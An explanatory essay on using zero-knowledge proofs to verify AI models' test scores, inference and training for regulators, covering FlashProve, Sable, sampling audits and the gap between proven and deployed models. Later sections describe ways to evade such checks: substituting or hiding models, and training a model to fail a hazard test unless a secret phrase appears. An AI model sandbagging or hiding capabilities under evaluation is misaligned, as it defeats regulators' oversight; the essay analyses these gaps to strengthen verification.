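If a meter on each chip signed a daily reading, the developer could prove that the month's signed readings total less than 1,000 without revealing any single day's figure. But if someone tampers with a meter so that it records 20 units instead of 40, the proof will still pass, because the readings add up to the stated total. The rainfall supplier in the drought insurance contract poses the same problem. The regulator has to trust the meters' maker and whoever protects the meters from tampering. Someone also has to count the chips,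 since a chip without a meter produces no readings.

Verifying a chip's location also requires a measurement. A checker can send the chip a random number and time its signed reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from at most 150 kilometres away. The timing locates the signing key, which may no longer be in the chip. An owner who has extracted the key can leave a copy on a computer near the checker and move the chip abroad. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the recorded time was short enough without revealing the chip's exact distance, but it couldn't show that the clock was right or that the key was still inside the chip.

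## What a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model establishes

A developer can prove a model's test score without asking a regulator to trust a meter or the maker of a processor, because the score, unlike a chip's location, is calculated rather than measured.

Suppose a law allows a developer to serve a model only if the model scores at most *T* on a test of hazardous capability. The test might be 1,000 multiple-choice questions about making biological weapons, with *T* set at 300 correct answers. A regulator could run the test itself if it had the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, but developers guard these closely. Without the weights, the regulator has to trust the score the developer reports.

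### What the developer has to prove

The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, *C*₁, and the regulator publishes a commitment to the test, *C*₂. The developer then proves this statement:

*The prover knows weights W and a test D such that W matches C₁, D matches C₂, and W scores at most T on D.*

Everyone can see the two commitments, the threshold *T*, the scoring rule and the circuit. The circuit reveals the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers. The weights, the questions, the model's answers and the exact score stay hidden, but everyone learns that the score is no higher than *T*.

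The statement has to say that the prover "knows" the weights, not just that suitable weights exist. A commitment is far shorter than the weights, so an enormous number of sets of weights match it, and some of them would score zero. Almost any developer could truthfully claim that such weights exist. Designers therefore aim for knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can make an acceptable proof must hold a witness. Nobody can feasibly find two sets of weights with the same commitment, so a developer who knows matching weights knows the ones it committed to. Song (2026) requires knowledge soundness in *FlashProve-Next* for a similar reason, since the claim there is that a provider holds the record of a calculation.

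The developer also needs the questions to make the proof, so the order of events matters. The regulator should publish *C*₂ first, then the developer should publish *C*₁, and the regulator should send the questions only after both are published. That way, the regulator can't change the test after seeing how the model performs, and the developer can't train the model to fail those particular questions.

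### How a neural network becomes a circuit

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results, which a circuit can do. But the weights are fractions, and between the multiplications the model applies non-linear functions, which a circuit can't compute directly. The developer scales and rounds the fractions to whole numbers and uses lookup tables for the functions.

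A toy model with two weights, 3 and −2, shows the method. Each question is a pair of numbers. The model multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −2, adds the results, and applies SiLU, the function *x*/(1 + e^−*x*), which many language models use. A public table lists the SiLU of every permitted whole number as a rounded number of tenths. An output of 10 or more counts as a correct answer.

| Question | Weighted sum | Table entry | Correct? |
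|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 39 | Yes |
| 1, 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | −3 | No |
| 3, 4 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 7 | No |

The circuit checks the three sums and checks that each one appears in the public table beside the claimed entry. It also counts the correct answers and compares the total with *T*. If *T* is 1, this model passes. The verifier never sees the weights 3 and −2 or any number in the rows above.

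Proofs about real models require two shortcuts. The first is a faster way to check the multiplication of matrices, the grids of numbers that a model's layers multiply. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 65 and 87, and multiplying the first matrix by those results gives 239 and 543. Multiplying the claimed product by 1 and 10 should give the same two numbers, and it does. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 553 and the check would have failed. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. Many proof systems for AI use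 a related method called sumcheck, which lets the verifier work from commitments to the matrices.

The other shortcut checks all the lookups together. Suppose a table contains 4, 7 and 9, and the prover looked up 4 twice and 7 once. The prover states how often it used each entry, and the verifier tests whether

1/(*x* − 4) + 1/(*x* − 4) + 1/(*x* − 7) = 2/(*x* − 4) + 1/(*x* − 7)

at a random *x*. The left side has one fraction for each lookup and the right side has one for each table entry used. Looking up 5, which isn't in the table, would add 1/(*x* − 5) to the left, and nothing on the right could match it.

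But circuits use modular arithmetic. Modulo 23, a cheat who looks up 5 exactly 23 times adds 23/(*x* − 5), which is zero because 23 is zero, so the test passes. This is a practical danger for large models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system whose modulus is about 2.1 billion. Running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, takes around 700 billion lookups, so a false value could easily appear often enough to vanish from the sum. Sable avoids this by checking the lookups in groups smaller than the modulus. It also proves limits on intermediate results, because a sum that exceeds the modulus would wrap around like the false quotient in the first-aider example.

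### Why the proof covers a whole-number copy

Developers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

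Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are handling. This can change which token the model chooses and, as Solberg explains, every token after it, so the same prompt and weights can produce different replies. A proof needs one definite answer, so designers replace the model with a whole-number version that fixes every rounding step.

The whole-number version of a model can score differently from the original on a test. On the MMLU test, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8 per cent and the original scored 83.2 per cent. If a rule set a maximum score of 82.5 per cent, the developer could prove that the whole-number version complied even though the original did not. Serving the whole-number version to customers would remove this discrepancy. Solberg wrote software to do this and found it slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of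 the model for one user at a time, but about a fifth slower at generating text for 32 users at once.

### Proofs of inference, evaluation and training

A proof of inference shows that committed weights produced a given output from a given input. A proof of evaluation covers many such calculations and the scoring, so it is the kind needed for the rule about hazardous capability. A proof of training shows that a stated procedure, run on committed data, produced the weights. It could support a different rule, such as a limit on the computing used in training, but it wouldn't show how dangerous the finished model was.

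*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration of proofs of evaluation, which let a developer keep the weights secret and prove that the committed model reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on a dataset. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) presented ZKAudit, which lets a developer prove that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, and then answer an auditor's questions about either with further proofs. The paper demonstrated ZKAudit on image classifiers and recommendation systems, which are far smaller than current language models.

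Training is much harder to prove than inference because it repeats a larger calculation over enormous amounts of data. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that laws increasingly use training compute to decide which models need special oversight, but regulators rely on developers to report it. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could replace these reports. Current systems that can handle large language models prove inference, and an evaluator has to combine their proofs to produce a test score.

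### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve, the most thoroughly documented of these systems, in November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Anthropic suggested in its announcement that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development (quoted in PYMNTS, *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities*, 2026).

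The developers tested FlashProve on a whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 16 or 17 billion of its parameters. FlashProve works only on models of this type.

A provider uses it in three stages:

1. The provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Clients download the commitment, a file of 6.5 MB.
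2. The model answers a request, and the provider makes a proof. One H100, a graphics processor that Nvidia sells for data centres, proves about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 18.8 MB.
3. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, without a graphics processor.

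Solberg says the provider has to prepare a new commitment after 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16 million requests. FlashProve takes about three minutes and forty seconds to prove a full batch at the reported speed, so users would receive their proofs well after their replies. Like STARKs, FlashProve relies on hash functions and needs no trusted setup.

Help Net Security reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong specifies in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with prompt processing. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate a reply one token at a time, which takes longer. These figures therefore overstate the extra GPU time needed for a request with a long reply.

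The workload looks manageable for a test that a developer must pass once per model. If each of the 1,000 questions filled the 1,024-token window, one H100 could prove all the answers in about 2.6 hours. The proofs would total about 19 GB, and a regulator could check them one after another in less than five hours. FlashProve doesn't hide requests or replies from the client, so a regulator who wrote the questions could read the proven answers and add up the score. Members of the public who didn't have the questions would need a further proof of the total.

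That calculation assumes short questions with one-word answers. Many tests of dangerous capabilities require a model to write long solutions or carry out a task over many steps, and a window of 1,024 tokens is too short for them.

### How much of a reply a proof covers

By default, FlashProve checks one token, the one the model ranks highest after the text in the window, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, and Ticong reports that it made no measurable difference to the speed. But this setting accepts tokens that the model didn't rank highest, within limits that someone has to choose, and it doesn't establish how the provider produced the text.

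FlashProve needs the looser setting because ordinary replies don't match the whole-number model exactly. Anthropic scored 192 stored replies from conventional floating-point software, without making full proofs for them. Each reply had at least one token that wasn't the whole-number model's first choice.

Solberg reports that FlashProve's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 per cent in another. If each position independently had a 6.8 per cent chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match the 16-bit model's throughout. A mismatch between the two replies therefore isn't evidence that a provider substituted another model.

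Providers also usually add randomness when choosing tokens, so that the model doesn't always give its first choice. FlashProve doesn't prove that a provider did this correctly. It also can't detect that a provider cut a reply short, since the shorter text passes as a complete reply. These gaps are serious for a customer checking a conversation, but they matter much less for a multiple-choice test, where the regulator can require the model's first choice and needs only one token.

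The proof hides the weights but not the architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic warns that the time it takes to make a proof could leak information about the weights, and the prototype does not address this risk. A developer that agreed to prove a test score would accept that risk.

### Two verifiers for the same proof

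FlashProve has two verifiers, one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. Its developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. One of them, Alessandro Chiesa, had also helped design BCTV14, the proof system that Zcash adopted without a proper security proof.

The C++ verifier has no such guarantee. It gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof, but it could still accept a false proof that the tests didn't include, and someone trying to cheat would need only one. A regulator could avoid this risk by using the Lean verifier, which is slower, because a slow check is tolerable when a developer's permission to serve a model depends on it.

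Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also warns that the paper, the protocol written in Lean and the code may not match. Somebody has to check the Lean statements against the paper's claims, and the developers supply an interactive tool to help. Nobody has formally verified the program that generates the proofs, so a mistake in it could still expose the weights.

### Other systems and who measured them

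In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge proofs of inference as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. By November, several teams were claiming much better results.

Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, designed Sable to prove entire replies, including the random choice of tokens and where the model stops. It handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it covers. Solberg also tested dishonest provers, which altered every message of a proof in turn and forged values that exploited wraparound. The verifier rejected them all.

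Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. A regulator can run a public model itself, but a proof would save it the cost of the graphics processors.

Song, an independent researcher, objects to using whole-number copies at all. FlashProve-Next instead checks randomly chosen parts of the original floating-point calculation and accepts each part if it is within the expected rounding error. The provider can leave its serving software almost unchanged.

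Checking only a sample means tolerating some cheating. If a provider falsifies a fraction *σ* of the work, a sample of *k* parts misses it with probability (1 − *σ*)^*k*. When *σ* is one half and *k* is 105, that probability is 1 in 2^105. Song chooses such a large sample because the provider can repeat the draw in private, as with any Fiat–Shamir challenge, and the design accounts for 2^64 attempts. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every request. Song argues that sampling catches the substitutions that save a provider substantial money, such as running a cheaper model. But the design doesn't protect against small changes to the text, which could turn a dangerous answer into a harmless one.

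Other teams have focused on proof size. *NANOZK* makes a separate proof for each layer of a model, and each proof is the same size however large the layer is. The verifier must also check that each layer's output is the next layer's input, or a prover could combine proofs of unrelated calculations. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, which uses recursive proofs and doesn't need a trusted setup. A recursive proof shows that a verifier accepted earlier proofs, so a client can check one proof instead of many.

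Companies have also announced results that are harder to compare. When Lagrange Labs (2026) released the code for its DeepProve system, it said the system had generated more than 12 million proofs and verified more than 3 million inferences in a year. Those totals don't show how large the models were or how long a proof took. Attestable, which launched in August 2026, reported speeds of 53 to 77 tokens a second. According to noze, Attestable called its figures alpha results, and Infobae reports that it has not published its code.

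| System | Model | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for each inference | Its designers, as Solberg cites them |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Anthropic, a competitor, according to Infobae |
| Attestable | A different model | 53–77 tokens a second on one H100 | Attestable |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | Anthropic |
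| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | About 44 tokens a second on one RTX PRO 6000, without zero knowledge | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for a proof about sampled parts of a response | Song |

These figures come from the systems' developers or their competitors, and they describe different tasks, so ranking the systems by speed would be misleading. If Anthropic's figures are right, FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster than VerInf on the same model, but differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes about as long per active parameter and token as Sable does on an ordinary model. FlashProve does this while hiding the weights, but on much shorter texts. Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the measurements for FlashProve, Sable and FlashProve-Next, because their developers published the code.

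### What the regulator no longer has to believe

A developer that reports its own test score can lower it in many ways. It can run a weaker model than the one it names, leave out the questions the model answers best, alter some answers or report a lower total. It can also run the test repeatedly with different random choices and report the lowest score, as the funding agency could with its grant evaluations.

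A proof of the rule's statement would prevent all of this, as long as the circuit and the verifier are correct. The developer can't use a different model because the weights must match *C*₁, and can't leave out a question because the test must match *C*₂. The circuit determines every answer and the total. Repeating the test wouldn't help the developer, because a model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives its first choice gets the same score every time.

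With a zero-knowledge proof, the regulator no longer has to take the developer's word for the calculation. Previously, it could get comparable assurance by obtaining the weights and running the test itself, sending inspectors to watch, or accepting a processor maker's attestation. Now it can check the result on an ordinary computer, even years later, without obtaining the weights or visiting the developer.

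## From a valid proof to a compliant developer

The proof in the example shows that the weights behind *C*₁ score at most *T* on the regulator's test. It does not show which model answers the developer's customers, so a developer could supply a valid proof and still break the law.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, present ZKMLOps, a framework for adding zero-knowledge proofs to the routine work of building and running machine learning models. In their example, a financial institution must show an auditor that its credit risk scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model. They write that such auditing "relocates" trust rather than eliminating it. The auditor relies on the soundness of the proof system and on the commitment that ties each proof to a particular model and circuit, instead of on the institution's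 honesty.

### Whom ZKMLOps trusts

Their threat model adds several people to those two foundations:

- The programmers of the proof software, whose code the framework treats as trusted. It leaves the detection of tampering to signed inventories of software components.
- Whoever controls the computer that runs the framework's scripts. Soundness protects the auditor from a doctored prover, but not from a doctored setup or verifier.
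- The organisers of the trusted setup, if the proof system needs one. The framework accepts a setup only if the public can observe it.
- The auditor, who may be curious about the institution's secrets but is supposed to follow the protocol.

Nobody has to trust the company that stores the files, because changing the stored model or circuit breaks the commitment and invalidates every earlier proof.

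"Relocates" understates the proof's effect on the score itself, because the institution could now falsify the score only through a flaw in the software or with help from one of these other parties. The word is more accurate for what the proof doesn't cover.

The experiments tested whether the framework runs smoothly. On an Apple workstation, Scaramuzza and colleagues proved predictions by a credit model with 7,800 parameters in about 0.7 seconds, and by image classifiers with up to 3.5 million parameters in about 8 seconds. The framework's bookkeeping added roughly half a second. The researchers did not run the framework at a real financial institution, and the models are tiny compared with a language model.

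After a proof passes, the auditor still has to find out where the approved inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches what the regulator requires, and whether the approved model is the one in use.

### Another model behind the same name

Scaramuzza and colleagues call the last of these problems the deployment integrity gap. A dishonest company can keep proving facts about the model it committed to while running a different one.

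*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) had already asked how people who receive a model's predictions could know that the predictions come from the audited model, and proposed a trusted registry of models and audits. Customers could use the registry to see which commitment the regulator approved, but they would still need evidence linking a reply to that commitment.

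Most research on the problem concerns providers who want to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes as a smaller model, a compressed copy, a model from another family, or a variant with extra training. Under the hazard rule, a developer might instead prove the score of a weak model and serve a more capable one, because customers pay for capability. The substitute could cost more to run, so a safeguard that assumes it is cheaper may not work.

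ZKMLOps leaves the gap open but suggests three remedies:

- Attestation of the running service makes the regulator rely on the processor's maker and on whoever guards the machines.
- A signed log of every model loaded is only as honest as the party that signs it.
- A chain of hashes covering every request and reply prevents the developer from rewriting the record later, but a false entry stays in the chain until somebody checks it.

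*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that the cloud company hosting a model compare the hash of the model's weights with the approved hash and refuse to run any model that doesn't match. This makes the cloud company a trusted third party, and it doesn't help when a developer owns its data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adds that cloud companies largely can't tell which model a customer has deployed without looking at confidential code or data.

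A developer could show compliance for its declared service by proving every reply, but FlashProve's proofs take about 72 times as much computing as generating the replies, so the developer could feasibly prove only a few.

### Checking a random sample of replies

A regulator could organise the checks as follows.

1. The developer adds every request and reply to a log as it serves them, and gives each customer a receipt.
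2. At the end of the month, it publishes a commitment to the whole log.
3. The regulator draws 0.1 per cent of the entries at random.
4. For each one, the developer proves that the weights behind *C*₁ produced the logged reply. The regulator counts a missing proof as a failure.

Suppose the developer served a million replies and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, came from another model. Each of those has a 0.999 probability of not being drawn, so the probability that none of them is drawn is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045 per cent. The regulator therefore has about a 99.995 per cent chance of catching the developer. If there were only 100,000 replies, 1,000 would be substitutes and the chance would fall to 63 per cent.

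A regulator who checks a share *s* of the log has a probability of 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m* of catching at least one of *m* substituted replies. For a given *s*, this probability depends on how many replies the developer substituted, not on what fraction of its traffic they made up.

| Substituted replies | Regulator checks 0.1% | Regulator checks 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% |
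| 10,000 | 99.995% | Almost 100% |
| *Extra computing for the developer* | *About 7%* | *About 72%* |

Sampling therefore takes little computing to catch a developer that substitutes models on a large scale. It works much less well against a developer that gives a single customer a hundred dangerous replies. To catch that developer 95 per cent of the time, the regulator would have to check about 3 per cent of the log, and the proofs would more than triple the developer's computing.

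These figures assume that the developer commits to every reply before the draw and can't predict which entries the regulator will choose. If it could predict them, it would use the approved model for those entries and another for the rest. The developer and the regulator can produce the random numbers together, by each committing to a secret number and then revealing it. The sum of the two numbers is unpredictable as long as one side is honest. Whoever reveals second could refuse after working out the result, so the rules have to penalise refusing.

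The developer might also leave a reply out of the log, or log the approved model's answer while sending the customer a different one. Only the customer can notice this, by comparing the receipt with the log. If the developer falsified or omitted 10,000 entries and each affected customer had a one in a thousand chance of checking, there would be the same 99.995 per cent chance that somebody would notice, though a customer who wanted the dangerous model wouldn't complain.

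The regulator would also read the sampled conversations unless the proofs hid them, which FlashProve's don't.

### What other sampling schemes assume

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a disguised auditor instead of sampling requests from a log. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, reveals itself when the replies arrive, and asks the provider to show that the committed model produced them. To allow for rounding differences, the check measures how far the served model's probabilities for each next token are from those of a full-precision version. It flags a reply if too many of the differences are large.

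When a smaller model replaced a larger one, the check flagged between 42 and 99 per cent of replies, depending on the models and the questions. When the provider ran the right model at lower precision, the check flagged 1.3 to 10.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues point out that a low detection rate is enough if cheating is common. If a tenth of replies are bad and the check catches 1 per cent of those, about 3,000 requests give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. They estimate, by extrapolating from a few thousand replies, that the check wrongly flags fewer than one honest reply in 100,000.

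The same weakness would invalidate the calculation for the regulator's log, because the 99.995 per cent figure is correct only if the check rejects every substituted reply. A draw of 1,000 entries from a million would contain about ten substitutes, and a check that caught 1 per cent of substitutes would expose the developer only about a tenth of the time.

Guo and colleagues assume an honest auditor whom the provider can't recognise, and a provider that cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests. They exclude a provider that uses more computing power to serve a different model, but the regulator in the example has to worry about that case. A developer could also serve the dangerous model only to chosen customers, so the disguised auditor would never receive it. A sample from a complete log could still include those customers' replies.

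Scaramuzza and colleagues describe IMMACULATE as attaching a full zero-knowledge proof to each sampled reply. IMMACULATE's design allows this, but its prototype ran the checks in a protected area on an Intel processor, so its results depend on trusting Intel. In their own sampling experiment, Scaramuzza and colleagues measured overhead, not detection. They sampled 0.1 per cent of a stream of 300 predictions, so many runs would check nothing. Someone who falsified three of the predictions would escape detection 99.7 per cent of the time.

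Other methods avoid proofs but need access to the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests only the text a provider returns, measuring how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 US cents, it usually detected a provider that substituted 10 per cent of its replies. At 5 per cent, its success rate ranged from zero to 96 per cent, depending on the substitute and the type of request. The auditor must be able to run the claimed model, so the method does not work for a developer that keeps its weights secret. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* hides test tokens in a user's encrypted prompt and compares the model's response with a stored list of correct results. This method also assumes public weights and a trusted party to compile the list.

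### Two versions of the same weights

Even an honest developer may serve a model slightly different from the one in its proof, because the proof covers a copy that uses whole numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that current tools introduce relative errors of up to 0.1 per cent. They ask the audited company's architect to make sure that the error is too small to affect compliance, or to have the company prove a separate limit on it. Without proof of that limit, the auditor relies on an employee of the company.

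A 0.1 per cent error is easy to interpret in a credit score, but in a language model it can change the whole reply. Solberg found that Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard set of Wikipedia text.

The regulator could require a margin. If the two versions give different answers to at most 20 of the 1,000 questions, their scores differ by at most 20, so a proved score of 280 means the served version scores at most 300. But someone with the weights has to run both versions to count the differing answers, and the regulator has to trust that person unless the developer serves the whole-number version.

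FlashProve-Next avoids the whole-number copy by tolerating rounding errors, but this reopens part of the deployment gap. Song explains that the proof shows the provider has a calculation consistent with the committed model, not which processor did what. This would be harmless if the match had to be exact, because the customer would still get exactly what the approved model would have written. With a tolerance, a developer could write a reply with another model, then run the approved model over the text and produce a valid proof if enough of the tokens were ones the approved model might have chosen.

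### Models that nobody declared

A developer might run a second model without committing to it, perhaps for its own staff or a few customers. The developer can prove everything about the first model and log its every reply without revealing that the second exists, so the regulator relies on the developer to declare all its models.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, a way to prove such a negative. The developer accounts for every job in its data centres and shows that none broke the rule and that together they used the full capacity. The proofs can keep the details of each job private, but somebody has to establish the capacity independently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests sensors outside the chips that estimate how much computing a site does. The sensors raise the same problem of trust as meters on chips,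 and inspectors would also have to find all the sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centres keep a register of the jobs they run, and that a data centre both sides trust re-run parts of some of them. Re-running a job can expose a false entry but not a missing one, so the method still depends on having a total to check the register against.

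These proposals mainly aim to detect large training runs, which need a great deal of computing for a long time. Serving a finished model needs much less. Suppose a developer has 100,000 graphics processors and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of their use. The other 2 per cent is equivalent to 2,000 processors. Anthropic's comparison set-up for FlashProve used eight processors, so 2,000 could run about 250 copies of a model like Llama 4 Maverick. Accounting that is good enough to rule out a secret training run may therefore still leave a developer with plenty of processors to serve a model secretly.

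Closer accounting also carries a risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some ways of verifying what chips are doing could enable "far-reaching control and monitoring" of those chips. It suggests limiting the regulator to data that developers send voluntarily, but a developer with a secret model would have a reason to withhold that data.

### Records with a false history

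In the example, the regulator wrote the test, so it knows the questions are authentic. If it suspected the developer of training the model to fail, it might also want the training records, but it wouldn't know whether those were authentic. A proof of training wouldn't show that the records were accurate and complete, because the developer could have mislabelled the data before committing to them, or left out a later round of training that changed the model.

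*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) notes that earlier proof systems do not show that training data came from an approved source. In its design, an authority such as a hospital signs information about a dataset, and the model's owner proves in zero knowledge that the model is tied to that dataset. Users must then trust the authority to describe the data correctly and protect its signing key. To reduce computation, the design does not prove every step of training. The proof is meant to show that the model couldn't have reached its final state without the approved data, which is weaker than showing that the owner used no other data. A regulator looking for hidden training would need the stronger guarantee.

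In *AIBoMGen* (2026), engineers submit the model, data and settings to a platform, which runs the training and signs a list of hashes of the inputs and outputs. An outsider can check that a dataset matches the list. This stops the engineers from inventing the training record afterwards, provided they don't control the platform. The prototype handles only image and tabular data, and a hash identifies a file without showing whether its contents are true.

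### A test that misses the hazard

A model may be dangerous in ways the test doesn't measure, even if the developer serves the model it committed to, runs the version covered by the proof, has no other models and keeps honest records. A low score on questions about biological weapons might mean that the model can't answer them, or that it can but withholds the answers.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal as a precedent for software that behaves differently under audit. The company's diesel cars detected when they were being officially tested and limited their pollution during the test. The cars ran the same software on the road, so a commitment to that software or an attestation of it would have matched. Measurements on the road revealed the higher emissions.

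A developer could similarly train a model to answer multiple-choice questions about biology badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Hiding the questions until the developer has committed to the weights doesn't prevent this, because the developer can still train the model on the subject and the format. Every proof would be valid because the committed model does fail the test. Studies of fairness audits have reached similar conclusions. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that bigger audits reduce the scope for manipulation without eliminating it, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) finds that hiding the questions isn't always enough.

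The worked rule even hides one sign of cheating, a score well below chance. If each of the 1,000 questions has four options, a model that guesses at random gets about 250 right, and scores below 210 less than 0.2 per cent of the time. A model that scores 50 must be able to identify many of the correct answers in order to avoid them. But the proof shows only that the score is at most 300, so the regulator can't distinguish that model from one that guesses. The regulator could ask for a proof that the score lies between 210 and 300. This would catch some cheating, but a developer could still pass by training its model to guess.

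A better remedy is to test the model in conditions closer to its use, as the road tests did for cars. Independent evaluators could set long practical tasks, vary the wording of the prompts, and train the model further to recover any hidden abilities. They would need access to the weights, or to a protected environment that holds them, which is more than a developer gives when it proves one score. The regulator would then rely on the evaluators' skill and independence, since a proof of the results can't show how thoroughly they tested the model.

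## Who writes the rule, runs the verifier and acts on the result

However thorough a test of a model is, somebody with legal authority has to decide beforehand which developers must take it and which results are acceptable, and afterwards what to do about a developer that fails. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model met the conditions in a rule, but it gives nobody the right to set or enforce those conditions.

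### From a law to a statement

In the example rule, the threshold *T* is 300 correct answers out of 1,000, so a model that scores 310 fails. It would have passed if the regulator had chosen 320. The right threshold depends on how much danger people will accept in exchange for a useful model, so it can't be calculated.

A legislature might not mention a number at all. It might simply forbid developers to serve models with hazardous capabilities, and leave officials to turn that phrase into something a circuit can check. The officials would then face choices that the legislature never made:

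- They have to pick questions to stand for "hazardous capabilities". If all the questions concern biology, a model that excels at chemical weapons can pass.
- They have to decide whether a developer "serves" a model that only its own staff use.
- They have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The commitment changes if the developer alters a single weight, so it can't distinguish a small correction from a new round of training.

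The last choice depends partly on how much computing the proofs take. At FlashProve's reported speed, a developer that updated its model every week would need only about 135 hours of processor time a year to prove the model's answers to 1,000 short questions after each update, so the regulator could demand a proof for every version. A test made of long practical tasks would take far more processor time, and officials would have to say which updates were small enough to skip it.

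A precise statement can still fail to capture the purpose of a law. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books flights. Earlier tests checked only whether the final booking was correct, so they could pass an agent that had made a huge mistake along the way. A developer could give a sound proof that its agent passed such a test even if the agent had made a mistake of this kind.

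Officials also depend on programmers to write the circuit, and a lawyer who knows what the statute means usually can't read the equations. A court might rule a year later that the official statement had left out one of the statute's requirements. Every proof would still be valid, but somebody would have to decide whether to punish developers who had relied on the official statement.

### Control of the official verifier

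Anyone can write a program that checks a proof, but only the verifier that the regulator accepts has legal effect. Whoever can replace that verifier has power similar to that of the holders of a rollup's upgrade keys. Blockchain users can sometimes refuse an update and carry on under the old rules, but a developer can't keep using an old verifier, because the developer's permission to serve a model depends on the current one.

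The choice of verifier can also determine which models are lawful. FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, so a regulator that accepted only FlashProve would exclude every other design, whether or not it meant to.

Flaws in the verifier create harder decisions. Suppose a developer proves its model's score in January, and in March a researcher discovers that the verifier lacks a necessary check. The January proof might be honest or forged. The regulator can leave the model in service and accept the risk, or suspend it until the developer makes a new proof. Suspension would punish an honest developer for someone else's mistake. The regulator also has to decide when to tell the public. The company behind Zcash hid its counterfeiting flaw for eleven months, and a regulator that did the same would know that developers could cheat while everyone else still relied on the proofs.

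### Acting on the result

A smart contract can withhold money when a proof fails because it already controls the money. An AI model runs in the developer's own data centre, so an official with the legal power to withdraw it has to order its withdrawal.

The power to act on a test result can have little to do with the quality of the test. In June 2026, the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before allowing their release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government's leverage came from trade law, and officials decided when the improvements were good enough.

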